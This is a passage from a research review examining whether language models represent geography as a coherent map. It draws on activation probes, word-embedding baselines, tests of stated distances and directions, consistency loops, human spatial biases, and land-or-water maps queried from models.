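Their method, supervised MDS, begins with the cities' true coordinates. To test for a sphere, the researchers computed the straight-line distance through the Earth between each pair of cities and converted these distances into positions with classical MDS. Since such distances fit exactly in three dimensions, this step recovers the cities' positions on the globe, perhaps rotated. They then used ridge regression to predict these positions from the activations. The score is the stress between the predicted and intended layouts on held-out examples.

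In all three models, the sphere fitted slightly better than a flat map, a cylinder or a layout based on distances along the Earth's surface. If the published scores use natural logarithms, the typical error was 32 to 34 percent of the typical distance between cities for the sphere, and 35 to 37 percent for the next-best shape.

The supervision limits what this result shows. Ordinary MDS finds a layout that fits the distances between the model's activations, while supervised MDS finds a linear transformation of the activations that reproduces real-world distances. Tiblias and colleagues note that this amounts to fitting a linear probe. The transformation can ignore most directions in the activation space and stretch the rest, so a good fit is possible even if the raw distances are nothing like those on a globe. A model that stored only country labels would also fit a sphere well.

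Tiblias and colleagues checked their method by shuffling the labels, which should make a good fit impossible. For dates and times, the shuffled data never scored above 1.0, on a scale where higher is better. Cities scored between 2.1 and 2.3 when fitted to a sphere, but the researchers report no shuffled result for cities. Despite this fit, the models were not good at comparing distances. Each question had two people as possible answers, so guessing between them would be right half the time. The three models were right 49 to 55 percent of the time.

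The blog post *There is a globe in your LLM* describes a simpler probe that predicts each landmark's position in three dimensions directly. The probe reads activations from 70 percent of the way through the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and uses Gurnee and Tegmark's world list. On held-out landmarks, the average distance through the Earth between the true and predicted positions was 535 miles (861 km). Unlike the flat probe, the globe joins the two ends of the longitude scale, which answers Davis's objection that they did not meet. One of the three coordinates is also cos(latitude) × cos(longitude), which no weighted sum of latitude and longitude equals, so a linear probe could not recover the globe from a model that stored only those two numbers. But the globe probe could still be relying on country labels, as the flat probe could, because it can assign three numbers to each label as easily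 as two. The test also left out about 7,000 of the 40,000 landmarks because the model had named the wrong country for them, and the remaining landmarks are the ones for which country labels would work best.

Without fitting a probe, Feuerstein and colleagues examined how a Google embedding model represents longitude across the 180° meridian, where its values wrap around. Their axes ordered a set of famous places well, with correlations of 0.80 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. They then divided populated places into three stretches, running east from Manhattan to Budapest, from Budapest to Tokyo, and from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. The correlations with the true order were 0.79, 0.70 and 0.93, respectively. Because the correlation was high for the Pacific stretch, which crosses the 180° meridian, they suggested that the model may represent longitude as a circle.

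However, good order within each of three stretches does not show that the stretches join up, because three unrelated lines would give the same correlations. Feuerstein and colleagues also included the country in each name, as in "Manhattan, United States", so an ordering of countries would account for much of the result. The words in a name may also matter as much as the place. The Statue of Liberty was far from New York on their map, and they suspect that the cause was its many replicas or the ordinary words "statue" and "liberty".

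### Moving a city inside the model

Even if the activations form an accurate globe, the model may not use it. Chen and colleagues tested this with causal interventions, editing activations and observing the effect on the output. They first fitted a coordinate probe. Then, for each city, they repeatedly made the small change to the activation that would most reduce the probe's error. This moved the probe's prediction towards the city's true location, and the opposite changes moved it away.

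Chen and colleagues used a separate classifier to predict each city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Moving a city's activation towards its true location raised the classifier's accuracy, moving it away lowered the accuracy, and random changes had no effect. They also pushed Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change its answer.

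In another experiment, Chen and colleagues edited GPT-Neo's activation in layer 12 and had the model complete a sentence about which country a city is in. Eighty steps towards the true location raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while eighty steps away from it cut accuracy by about 50 points, to almost zero. They suggest that the difference arose because the model was already close to its best. The drop could also have occurred because the edits damaged the activation more generally, since steps that increase the probe's error can continue without limit and take an activation far outside the range that later layers normally receive. The researchers describe a comparison with random changes only for the classifier, not for this experiment.

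The Tokyo edit is better evidence, because it changed the scores of whole regions in the expected direction. But it still concerns countries, and a model can name a city's country without knowing any distances. One could test for a single map by moving Tokyo in the same way and then asking the model how far Tokyo is from Lima and Seoul. If the model used one map, both answers would change by the amounts the new location requires.

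### Coordinates from word statistics

One objection to all these results is that producing them does not require a language model. People often mention nearby places together, and they describe them in similar words because the places share a climate, a language and a government. A simple count of which words occur near each other therefore contains a good deal of geographic information.

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009), the psychologists Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan used newspaper text to compute how similar the contexts of the 50 largest American cities were, then applied multidimensional scaling (MDS) to the similarities. The cities' positions in the resulting layout correlated with their real longitudes and latitudes.

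In March 2026, Barenholtz used this idea to challenge the probing results. He fitted the same kind of probe as Gurnee and Tegmark, but to static word embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context. For 100 large cities, GloVe embeddings gave an R² of 0.71 for latitude and 0.78 for longitude, and Word2Vec embeddings gave 0.66 and 0.87. The probes could not usefully predict elevation, population or income per person, so they could not simply fit any property he chose.

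To find out which words account for the signal, Barenholtz compared each city's vector with those of thousands of common English words. The words most typical of warm cities included "dengue", "coconut" and "crocodile". Those most typical of cold cities included "chemist", "violinist" and "skiing", which reflect Europe's institutions as much as its weather. A city's similarity to "cold" minus its similarity to "warm" correlated with latitude at 0.61 on its own.

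He then tested the role of such words by ablation, which means deleting part of a representation and measuring what is lost. He found the 20 directions that account for most of the variation among the vectors of 68 words for countries, and removed those directions from every city's vector. The R² for latitude fell by 0.41, from 0.71 to 0.30, and the R² for longitude fell by 0.14. Removing the directions for six groups of words together, 105 in all, left the R² for latitude at 0.27. Removing 105 random directions lowered R² by only 0.05.

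With 100 cities, the probe had only about 20 held-out cities to predict, so these figures are rough. In a later revision, Barenholtz replaced the cities with 33,500 places from Gurnee and Tegmark's own list. The GloVe scores dropped to 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing the country directions lowered each score by about 0.09, compared with 0.03 and 0.06 for sets of random words with similar frequencies. Country names therefore still matter more than chance would predict, but most of the signal remains without them. The larger test weakens the March version's claim that a few kinds of words carry most of the geographic information. It supports the basic argument, because static vectors still account for about half of the variation in the coordinates.

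### Do language models add anything?

One could reply that language models score higher. The revised paper allows a direct comparison for places that also have their own vector in Wikipedia2Vec. Wikipedia2Vec is also static, but it learns one vector for each Wikipedia article, so Boston in Lincolnshire and Boston in Massachusetts have separate vectors. For GloVe and fastText, Barenholtz instead averaged the vectors of the words in each name.

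| Representation | R², latitude | R², longitude |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe (static) | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| fastText (static) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Wikipedia2Vec (static) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-2.8B (language model) | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Llama-2-7B (language model) | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Much of the gap between GloVe and the language models disappears when each static vector represents a specific place rather than an ambiguous name such as "Boston", as in Wikipedia2Vec. Barenholtz acknowledges that this comparison favours the static vectors, since a language model has to identify the place from its name alone, and Wikipedia2Vec was trained on the same encyclopedia that supplied the list of places. Even so, Llama-2-7B had a median error of 758 km, against 2,448 km for Wikipedia2Vec. He attributes most of this difference to Llama-2-7B putting more places in the right country, which word associations could also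 achieve with more text and longer vectors.

One of his supplementary tests is more favourable to the language models. He removed from Llama-2-7B's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country, and fitted a new probe to the remainder. The correlation between predicted and true positions within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. The original probe probably missed this local order because the fitting procedure minimises squared error, and errors between countries are much larger than errors within them.

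Barenholtz also removed whatever the GloVe vectors could predict beyond the country. The correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing the same amount at random left them at 0.54 and 0.52. The word vectors therefore explain part of the local order, but most of it remains. GloVe's averaged vectors are a weak baseline, and Wikipedia2Vec might explain more of it.

This result is relevant to coherence as well as accuracy. The new probe used a single formula for all countries, so the direction in the activation space that separates northern from southern places must be roughly the same in many of them. This would not happen if the model had unrelated national maps, each with its own direction for north. But the pooled correlation gives more weight to large countries with many places on the list, so a handful of them could account for much of it.

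All the representations failed the harder test, in which the probe had to predict the coordinates of places on a continent left out of its training. GloVe's static vectors had a pooled R² of −0.52 for latitude and −0.89 for longitude, somewhat worse than Llama-2-7B's scores. The test therefore gives no reason to think that language models have a layout of the continents that static vectors lack.

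### Can a map come from word statistics?

Another reply is that the geography does come from word statistics but can still form a map, because the source of information doesn't determine how well it fits together. Railway timetables contain no coordinates, yet Dokmanić and colleagues recovered a good map of Swiss cities from train times. Commenters on *There is a globe in your LLM* debated the same point. One objected that simple associations between place names would give a similar globe. Another answered that people could conclude either that language models have no world model, because word vectors obviously have none, or that word vectors have one too.

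In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) give both sides some support. They observe that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them, so January and March appear together as often as June and August. They prove that this kind of symmetry determines the shape that word vectors form, which is a circle for months. Their predictions also matched the representations in large language models. They offer the same explanation for why linear probes can read out cities' coordinates.

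The geometry originates in the text, which so far favours the deflationary side. But Karkada and colleagues also removed every sentence in which two months appeared together, and the circle remained. They prove that the geometry is this robust when a single hidden variable, here presumably the time of year, controls all the co-occurrences. If the same holds for places, a model could get the distance between two villages right even if no text mentions them together, because each village's associations with other places would be enough to locate it. A map also gives distances that nobody has measured directly.

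For places, the symmetry can only be approximate. Writers mention London and Paris together far more often than two villages that are equally far apart, and they are less likely to mention two places together if a border or a change of language separates them. The theory therefore predicts a distorted layout, but the amount of distortion has to be measured.

### Where vocabulary and distance disagree

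Tests based on distances can distinguish a layout from a set of country labels. Such labels give a probe a high score but leave every pair of countries equally far apart, so a high correlation with real distances would rule out a representation made only of these labels. The tests cannot settle where a model's geography came from, although a model trained only on text must have learned it from text. Nor would a high correlation show that the model has gone beyond word associations, since Louwerse and Zwaan obtained their layout from associations alone. If the places tested are spread across the world, the correlation would also show little about how they are arranged within each country, because the positions of the countries determine most of the distances.

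Cases in which a place shares more vocabulary with a distant place than with a nearby one would be more informative. Malmö, in southern Sweden, is less than 30 km from Copenhagen and about 1,400 km from Kiruna, in Sweden's far north, but it shares a language, a government and national newspapers with Kiruna. If Malmö's activation were closer to Kiruna's than to Copenhagen's, and similar cases followed the same pattern, nationality would be affecting the arrangement more than distance. The opposite pattern would be evidence for distance, but only if writers seldom mention the nearby places together. Malmö and Copenhagen don't meet that condition, because a well-known bridge connects them and many texts name both.

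Barenholtz recommends tests of this sort, in which a place's location differs from what its name and associations suggest. He also recommends that researchers always run static vectors on the same items. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Tiblias and colleagues included that baseline, so we can't tell whether a τ of 0.2 between countries is better than the score GloVe would get.

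## Do the distances and directions a model states fit together?

A model's answers are in some ways easier to test than its activations. A stated distance comes in kilometres, so researchers don't have to decide which of several thousand activation dimensions to include. But an answer also depends on the wording of the question and on the model's arithmetic. Most studies have compared each answer with the true value, and very few have compared the answers with each other.

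### Distances between cities

In 2023, Bhandari and colleagues had the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model estimate the distances between 93 cities in the contiguous United States by completing sentences such as "The distance in kilometers between Albany, New York and Dallas, Texas is". Its answers had a correlation of 0.92 with the true distances.

The researchers then used multidimensional scaling (MDS) to locate each city from its distances to the others. For each city, they fitted a shift, a rotation and a change of scale to the other cities, then used these to convert the city's position in the layout into a latitude and longitude. The table gives the average distance between the estimated and real locations. The last column is for layouts that used only cities in the same census division, of which there are nine.

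| Source of the distances | Whole country | Within a division |
|---|---|---|
| True distances | 190 km | 57 km |
| Distances stated by the model | 347 km | 177 km |
| How often the model named one city as "near" the other | 751 km | 329 km |
| How often web text mentions both cities in one sentence | 1,237 km | 426 km |
| Random | 1,440 km | 483 km |

True distances should reproduce the map almost exactly, so an error of 190 km needs explaining. The procedure treats degrees of latitude and longitude as equally long, but at 40° N a degree of longitude covers about 85 km and a degree of latitude about 111 km. Rotating a layout in kilometres and rescaling it by a single factor cannot correct for this difference, which probably accounts for most of the error. Within a division, where this problem is smaller, the model's distances produced three times the error that true distances did. The model's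 local geography was therefore worse than one would infer from the national figures.

The procedure also made an accurate layout somewhat easier to reach, because it started from the true coordinates of the other cities. It then moved the points step by step to reduce the mismatch, so it could stop close to where it started. This can't explain the whole result, because the layout based on counts from web text started from the same coordinates and still had an error of 1,237 km.

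The correlation of 0.92 shows that the model's distances were fairly accurate, but not whether they were coherent. About 15 percent of the variation is unexplained. If the distances had a standard deviation of 1,000 km, the typical error would be about 390 km, even after the best rescaling. Errors of that size could all come from one distorted map, or the distances could contradict each other in thousands of triangles.

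A model's stated distances can correlate perfectly with the true ones and still not fit together. Suppose three towns lie along a straight road, each 500 km from the next, and a model subtracts 100 km from every true distance. Its answers of 400, 400 and 900 km have a correlation of exactly 1 with the truth, but the direct distance between the outer towns is 100 km longer than the route through the middle town.

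The 93 cities form 4,278 pairs, plenty for a test of coherence. Bhandari and colleagues report neither the number of failed triangles nor the stress of the layout, though both could be computed from the same answers.

A model may give different distances for the same two little-known places, leaving no single answer to test. Karimi and Janowicz (2024), in *Exploring challenges of Large Language Models in estimating the distance*, asked ChatGPT how far apart the small Iranian towns of Kashmar and Kesheh are. It answered 110 km in English, 57 km in Persian and 465 km in English when the question included the provinces. The road distance is 895 km. For Vienna and Salzburg, it answered 295 km, which is almost exactly the road distance, while the straight-line distance is about 250 km.

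### Calculating from coordinates and remembering places

Recent models calculate distances very well when they have the coordinates. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 models on 57,800 questions in 17 tasks, without access to maps, search or code. In some tasks, the model gets the coordinates of two places and has to calculate the distance or initial bearing from one to the other. In another, it gets only the names of two cities on the same continent, 200 to 3,000 km apart, and has to identify whether the second is north, south, east or west of the first. The table shows six of the models' scores, out of 100.

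| Model | Distance, from coordinates | Bearing, from coordinates | Direction, from names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9 | 99.2 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.1 | 97.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 97.8 | 90.5 | 42.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6 | 84.5 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.3 | 72.7 | 87.2 |

The scores in the first two columns measure trigonometry. A calculator with the right formulas and no stored geographic data would get 100 on both. Only the last column depends on what the models have stored about places, and GPT-5.1's score drops by more than 41 points there.

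However, the answer key for that task is doubtful, because the question offers only four directions and most pairs of cities lie on a diagonal. In a similar task that supplies coordinates, one sample question asks for the direction from a point on the equator in Kenya to a point in Portugal. The keyed answer is west, but the initial bearing is about 321°, which is closer to north. GPT-5.1 scored only 70.7 on this similar task, even though it calculates bearings almost perfectly. Shared place names also cause errors. In another task, GPT-4.1 mistook Rye in Australia for Rye in England. The low scores on questions that use city names therefore can't be attributed entirely to geographic errors. A high score was possible, since Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 87.2 on the same questions, but it may have chosen directions for diagonal pairs in the same way as the key.

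Models that do well on one task tend to do well on the others, with some large exceptions. Across the 14 models, the rank correlation is 0.91 between the distance and bearing scores, and 0.69 between bearings from coordinates and directions from names. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked ninth on bearings but first on directions from names, while Qwen3-30B ranked sixth and twelfth. A general difference in quality between large and small models could produce correlations this large, so the correlations don't show that a model uses the same map for each task.

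Training can also improve performance on one task while worsening it on another. When Truong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B further on questions from the benchmark, its score for the areas of polygons rose from 0 to 25.9, but its score for directions from names fell from 42.5 to 22.9, below the 25 expected from guessing.

The models were much weaker at linking names with exact coordinates. Given a city's coordinates, the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right city 23 percent of the time and the right country about 97 percent of the time. Wrong answers were often a larger city nearby. Given a city's name and latitude, the models supplied a longitude within 0.1 degrees (about 11 km at the equator) only 8.3 percent of the time on average. These results show that the models' geography is imprecise at short distances, though it could still be coherent.

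In one task, which is close to a triangle test, models judge whether a third city lies roughly on the direct path between two others, which means comparing the direct distance with the detour. The models averaged 86 percent. But the cities come from all over the world, so the third is rarely on the way, and a model that always answered no would probably score well too. Truong and colleagues did not check whether a model's answer agreed with the distances it would give for the three legs.

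### When the state misleads

An error in a stated direction is more informative if it follows a rule, as the human mistake about Reno and San Diego does. Stevens and Coupe reported that mistake in 1978, after asking people in San Diego to draw a line on a circle to show the direction of Reno. They argued that people remember where the states are and which state each city is in, and infer the cities' relative positions from that. Researchers call this hierarchical bias.

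Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, looked for the same bias in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the largest Llama-2 model. They wrote 14 questions about the direction from one city to another, and the models had to choose northeast, southeast, southwest or northwest. In seven of the questions, the position of the state, country or continent suggests a wrong answer. The researchers asked each question ten times, resetting the model each time. On the seven misleading questions, GPT-3.5 was right 16 percent of the time, GPT-4 33 percent and Llama-2 7 percent. On the other seven, all three models were right 86 to 89 percent of the time.

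Some of the misleading questions are ambiguous, though, because "direction" on a globe can mean two things. Fulman and colleagues compared latitudes and longitudes, as most people would, but over long distances the initial bearing of the shortest path can give a different answer. The table shows both directions and how many of the three models' 30 combined answers matched the researchers' key.

| Question | Answer by latitude and longitude | Initial bearing of the shortest path | Right answers |
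|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmington to Philadelphia | Northeast | 55° (northeast) | 15 |
| San Diego to Reno | Northwest | 343° (northwest) | 10 |
| Memphis to Milwaukee | Northeast | 11° (northeast) | 10 |
| Tijuana to San Antonio | Southeast | 96° (southeast) | 4 |
| Portland to Toronto | Southeast | 78° (northeast) | 0 |
| Monaco to Chicago | Southwest | 305° (northwest) | 0 |
| Rome to Philadelphia | Southwest | 301° (northwest) | 0 |

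For the last three questions, the usual wrong answer was the initial direction of the shortest path. A plane taking that path from Rome to Philadelphia does leave towards the northwest. Fulman and colleagues suspect the models gave this answer because people picture Europe as level with the United States or south of it, and they may well be right. But the answers would also be correct on a globe, so we can't tell from them which reason applied.

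Without those three questions, GPT-3.5 was right 28 percent of the time, GPT-4 58 percent and Llama-2 13 percent. These scores are still well below those on the ordinary questions, so all three models still show the bias, though the evidence now comes from just four questions. Of these, GPT-4 was right every time about Wilmington and Memphis, but only twice in ten about San Diego and once in ten about Tijuana.

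The misleading questions were also harder because their directions lie, on average, only 12 degrees from due north, south, east or west, compared with 19 degrees for the ordinary questions, so a smaller error can produce a wrong answer. Fulman and colleagues found that most wrong answers still had the nearest main direction right. For example, the models almost always put Toronto east of Portland. The small margins can't fully explain the errors, because all three models were right every time about Lisbon and New York, where the margin was only 2 degrees.

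### Does the bias make a map impossible?

The bias alone doesn't make a model incoherent, any more than it does a person. But a model's answers can contradict each other if it relies on the states' positions for some questions and the cities' real positions for others. For example, a model may well have read the popular trivia that Reno is west of Los Angeles. If it also says, correctly, that Los Angeles is west of San Diego, but infers from the states that San Diego is west of Reno, its three answers form a loop that no map of the region can fit.

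Fulman and colleagues did not test such loops, but they did notice a mismatch between coordinates and directions. GPT-4 gave the right coordinates for Portland and Toronto, then a direction that was wrong according to their answer key. The strictest test of coherence checks for contradictions between two kinds of answer, but this mismatch may not be one, because the usual wrong answer was northeast, which agrees with the coordinates if direction is taken along the shortest path. San Diego and Reno would be a better pair for this test, since the direction is northwest whether or not it is taken along the shortest path.

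Truong and colleagues ran a larger version of the comparison. They put 22 questions of this type to GPT-4.1, with and without the cities' coordinates in the prompt. Without coordinates, it was right on 7 of 10 questions that tested hierarchical bias and on 2 of 4 about pairs that people wrongly imagine to be level with each other. With coordinates, it was right on all 14. GPT-4.1 could therefore work out these directions from the coordinates, and its errors came from not having the right ones available or not using them. To tell which, the researchers would have had to ask for the coordinates separately and check whether the wrong directions agreed with them.

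The other eight questions tested different biases, and GPT-4.1 got none of them right in either condition. Truong and colleagues attribute this to deeper limits in spatial reasoning. But a model that scored 97.5 on bearings seems unlikely to fail every comparison of two pairs of coordinates, so the questions themselves may be flawed. The paper's sample question offers only northeast and northwest as answers for the direction of Toronto from Portland, and neither matches the latitudes.

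### Opposite questions

The easiest way to check whether a model's answers agree with each other is to also ask the opposite question. Radouane and colleagues did this in August 2026 with eight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They asked about 506 wards (small electoral districts) in the metropolitan areas of England. The questions cover direction (north, south, east or west), distance (close or far) and topology (whether one area borders another or lies within it). Most of the opposite questions replace a word with its opposite, such as "west" with "east".

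The researchers count a pair of answers as consistent only if both are right, so their measure mixes coherence with accuracy. A model that places X on the wrong side of Y answers no to the true statement and yes to the false one, and this pair scores zero even though the two answers agree with each other.

The published figures make it possible to separate the two. In each pair, the right answer is yes to one question and no to the other, so a model that gives the same answer to both gets exactly one right. If the accuracy figure covers both questions in every pair, the share of pairs with the same answer twice is

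share = 2 × (accuracy − consistency)

Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 55 percent and a consistency of 26 percent, so it gave the same answer to both questions in about 59 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected from random answers. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share was 98 percent, so it answered yes to nearly everything or no to nearly everything. Answering yes to both questions is a contradiction, but answering no to both isn't necessarily one, because X could be north of Y and so neither east nor west of it in the sense used here.

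When the models reasoned before answering these questions, all eight became more consistent, and the share of identical answers fell to 43 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 74 to 43 percent for Qwen3-8B. Radouane and colleagues still describe reasoning as largely ineffective, because it made all eight less consistent on multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on those questions fell from 72 to 51 percent.

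What the models counted as "close" also depended on the question format. Radouane and colleagues estimated the distance at which each model switched from "close" to "far". For Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 17 km on yes-or-no questions and 43 km on multiple-choice questions, where the model could compare options. People use the word just as flexibly, so inconsistent answers about what is close are poor evidence that a model lacks a map.

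In their last experiment, the researchers included the answer in the prompt by giving the models the coordinates, the distance, the bearing and the number of kilometres that counted as close. Accuracy improved by an average of about 2 percentage points at best. If a small model can't correctly classify a place as close or not when the prompt gives the distance and the cut-off, its inconsistent answers are little evidence about the geography it has stored.

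### Loops of directions

The most direct test of coherence so far used larger models and better-known places. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models for the direction between each pair of 20 American cities and each pair of 51 states (presumably including Washington, D.C.). They asked about each pair in both orders, for a total of 380 questions about cities and 2,550 about states. The models could answer northeast, southeast, southwest or northwest.

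Each answer contains a claim about which place is farther east and another about which is farther north. Lin and colleagues treated each claim as an arrow from one place to another. If the answers are coherent, all the places can be ordered from west to east so that every east-west arrow points forward, and likewise from south to north. No such order exists if the arrows form a loop, or if one answer puts a city west of another and a second answer puts it east.

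The inconsistency score is the number of arrows that point backward in the researchers' line-up, divided by the number of pairs. It is an upper limit because finding the best line-up is computationally hard, so the researchers used an approximation. Each pair has two answers, so random answers would score close to 100 percent for a line-up fixed in advance, and somewhat less for one chosen to fit the answers. The table gives the scores for six of the models in percent.

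| Model | Cities, east-west | Cities, north-south | States, east-west | States, north-south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| o4-mini | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 82.2 | 25.5 | 88.2 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 83.9 | 17.9 | 73.8 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.8 | 75.1 | 79.5 | 79.0 |

Lin and colleagues stress that no model was fully consistent across all their tasks, which also covered dates and family trees. But for the American cities, GPT-4o's 380 answers contained no contradictions, and DeepSeek-R1's score of 1.1 percent corresponds to two backward arrows. These are strong results, because a model that reasoned from the positions of states for some pairs and of cities for others would probably produce loops. However, the test used only 20 well-known cities, so it may have included few pairs for which the states' positions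 are misleading.

The smaller models did much worse on east–west directions than on north–south ones. Lin and colleagues explain that many models made mistakes when comparing negative longitudes, such as −82 and −91. A model that always made this mistake would describe a mirror image of the country, with east and west swapped, and would score 0. The high scores mean that the models made the mistake only some of the time.

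This explanation also suggests that the better models may have passed by recalling the coordinates of both cities and comparing the numbers. Answers produced this way will fit on one map as long as the model recalls the same coordinates each time. They show that the model has a coherent list of positions and can use it, but not that it represents distance or direction separately from that list.

Unlike the other large models, Qwen3-235B had scores close to those of random answers. Lin and colleagues also gave the models an invented map of 20 objects with all the coordinates in the prompt. Qwen3-235B still had error scores of 63 and 73 percent, so its failure is probably not about geography. DeepSeek-V3 had error scores of 51 and 59 percent on the invented map, but was almost perfectly consistent about real cities. The format of the questions or how the researchers read the answers may have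 affected some of these results.

Researchers also used the invented map to test whether models could work out a layout from the distances between objects. GPT-4o made no errors when it had the coordinates, but its error scores rose to about 73 percent when it had only each object's distance east and north of the previous one. On the same task, o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, had error scores of 0 percent from east to west and 3 percent from north to south.

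Passing this test requires much less than a metric map. The answers only need to agree on which cities are east or north of which others. Stretching Texas to ten times its width while keeping the cities in the same order wouldn't change any answer. The test doesn't involve distances or distinguish a bearing of 5° from one of 85°.

There are few other direct tests on models from 2025 and 2026. *Thinking on Maps* (2025) includes pairs of opposite-direction questions for AI agents that have explored a city map, and *TurnBack* (2025) asks models to reverse a walking route. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) compares distances and angles within groups of three places, but takes them from a model's activations, not its stated answers. No published study appears to have counted how often a recent model's stated distances break the triangle inequality, or checked whether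 its distances and bearings around a closed loop lead back to the start. Models that calculate as well as GPT-5.1 could do well on both tests by recalling coordinates, but this is a guess.

### How consistent are people?

People would fail some of these tests too. In 1983, Moar and Bower reported that residents of Cambridge, England, remembered the angles between familiar streets as closer to 90 degrees than they are. For three streets that form a triangle, their judgements added up to more than 180 degrees, which is impossible for a flat triangle.

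A modest bias is enough to cause this. Suppose someone judges every angle to be a third of the way from its true size to 90 degrees. They would judge a triangle's angles of 50, 60 and 70 degrees to be about 63, 70 and 77 degrees, which add up to 210. Each judgement is off by less than 14 degrees, so they would all seem fairly accurate in a study that scored the angles one at a time.

The Cambridge judgements cannot all be true on any flat map, whereas the mistake about Reno could be true on a distorted one. Yet the people who made the Cambridge judgements presumably had no trouble getting around the city.

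If contradictory answers proved that a model had no map, they would also prove that the people of Cambridge had none. Some psychologists would accept that conclusion, since Warren and colleagues think that human navigators rely on a labelled graph instead of a map. Others would say that people have a map but simplify what they read from it. Either way, both models and people can give contradictory answers and still have a good deal of useful spatial knowledge.

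Whether a model's answers fit a single layout is a question of geometry, so a model that is as consistent as a person doesn't necessarily have one coherent map. Human results are more useful for judging how much inconsistency is remarkable, and for that researchers would need to give people and models the same questions under matching conditions. A model that recalls two sets of coordinates and applies a formula is more like a person with an atlas than one drawing a line from memory, so its answers should be compared with those of people who are allowed to look things up.

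The shared bias about states may not have the same cause in people and models either. Stevens and Coupe attributed it to the way people store locations. Fulman and colleagues suggest that language models may pick it up from human misconceptions in text. A model could say that Reno is east of San Diego because people have written so, or it could infer this from the positions of Nevada and California, as people seem to do. Testing models on pairs of small towns that nobody has compared in writing would help separate the two explanations. If a model gave the right coordinates for each town separately but still gave the wrong direction that their states suggest, it would be very unlikely to have copied the mistake from text.

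## What does a map rebuilt from a model's answers look like?

Multidimensional scaling builds a map from the distances a model states. Researchers can also build one by asking the model the same simple question about thousands of coordinates and colouring each point according to the answer. Errors are then visible on the map, such as an oversized island or a missing sea.

This method produces a picture regardless of what the model has learned, because each point gets one answer, and an answer about one point can't contradict an answer about another. Even random answers would produce a speckled picture. A picture made from one kind of question therefore can't test global coherence, and neither can a coordinate probe. To test it, researchers have to compare the picture with a map of the same area obtained another way.

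### One question for every point on the globe

Willison (2025), in *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?*, describes an experiment that a blogger called Henry ran on many language models. Henry sampled points across the globe, mostly at two-degree intervals of latitude and longitude, and asked about each one separately. The prompt told the model to answer only "Land" or "Water". At two-degree intervals, a full map takes 180 × 90 = 16,200 questions.

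The shade of each pixel comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words, rescaled to add up to 1:

shade = P(Land) ÷ (P(Land) + P(Water))

If a model gives "Land" a probability of 0.6 and "Water" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the shade is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Some companies don't release these probabilities, so for most of their models Henry asked each question four times and used the share of "Land" answers, which allows only five shades.

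In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the maps improve with size. The model with 500 million parameters answers "Land" everywhere. At 1.5 billion parameters, land is concentrated in the northeast quarter of the map, with little in the southwest. At 7 billion, early versions of the Americas and Oceania separate from Eurasia, and all the landmasses have smooth edges. Larger models add rough versions of Africa and South America, and the outlines sharpen as size increases further.

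The largest Llama 3.1 model and GPT-4.1 produced some of the best maps, but many large models still had regional faults. Readers of the post noticed that Australia is huge on the map from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and that Llama 3's map has a thin South America and patches of ocean in Asia. Many models show New Zealand as a separate landmass but join Madagascar to Africa. Map quality also depends on more than size. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, did worse than a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion, and a Qwen 2.5 model specialised for computer code did worse than the ordinary version.

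A continent can appear too big because the model leans towards answering "Land" regardless of the coordinates, which moves every coast on its map outwards. Researchers could correct for this by setting the cut-off between land and water so that land covers 29 percent of the globe, as it does in reality. If Australia were still too big after this correction, the map itself would be distorted.

### From smooth shapes to compression

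The small models' maps show smooth, broad ellipses. A model that had memorised individual places should show spikes of land around large cities, because text mentions them most. Henry infers from the smoothness that the models have compressed their geographic information, have some internal notion of geographical distance, and treat continents as natural units.

The ellipses are good evidence of compression, but they don't show that the model has a notion of distance, because points that are close together on the Earth usually have similar coordinates. A network that treats 40 and 42 alike will give smooth answers to almost any question about pairs of numbers. One reader tried the method on the Mandelbrot set, an intricate mathematical shape, by asking GPT-4o whether each pair of numbers belonged to it. This produced a crude picture with vertical bars in line with the shape's largest parts.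 The method can therefore produce a blurred picture even when no geography is involved.

Some errors on the maps also depend on the coordinates' numerical values rather than physical distance. One Qwen map has a cross made up of points whose latitude and longitude are the same number. A better test of Henry's claim would compare the blurring at the equator with the blurring at 60° N, where a degree of longitude covers half as much ground. The blurring should extend across about twice as many degrees of longitude at 60° N if it depends on distance over the ground, but across the same number at both latitudes if it depends on the similarity of the numbers.

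A commenter named Leo objected that the training text must have included large tables of coordinates, such as those from GeoNames and OpenStreetMap. On this view, the pictures show which patterns in those tables the models retained. Henry replied to a similar comment that the exact question about land and water is very unlikely to be in the training text, so the models must have some more general map.

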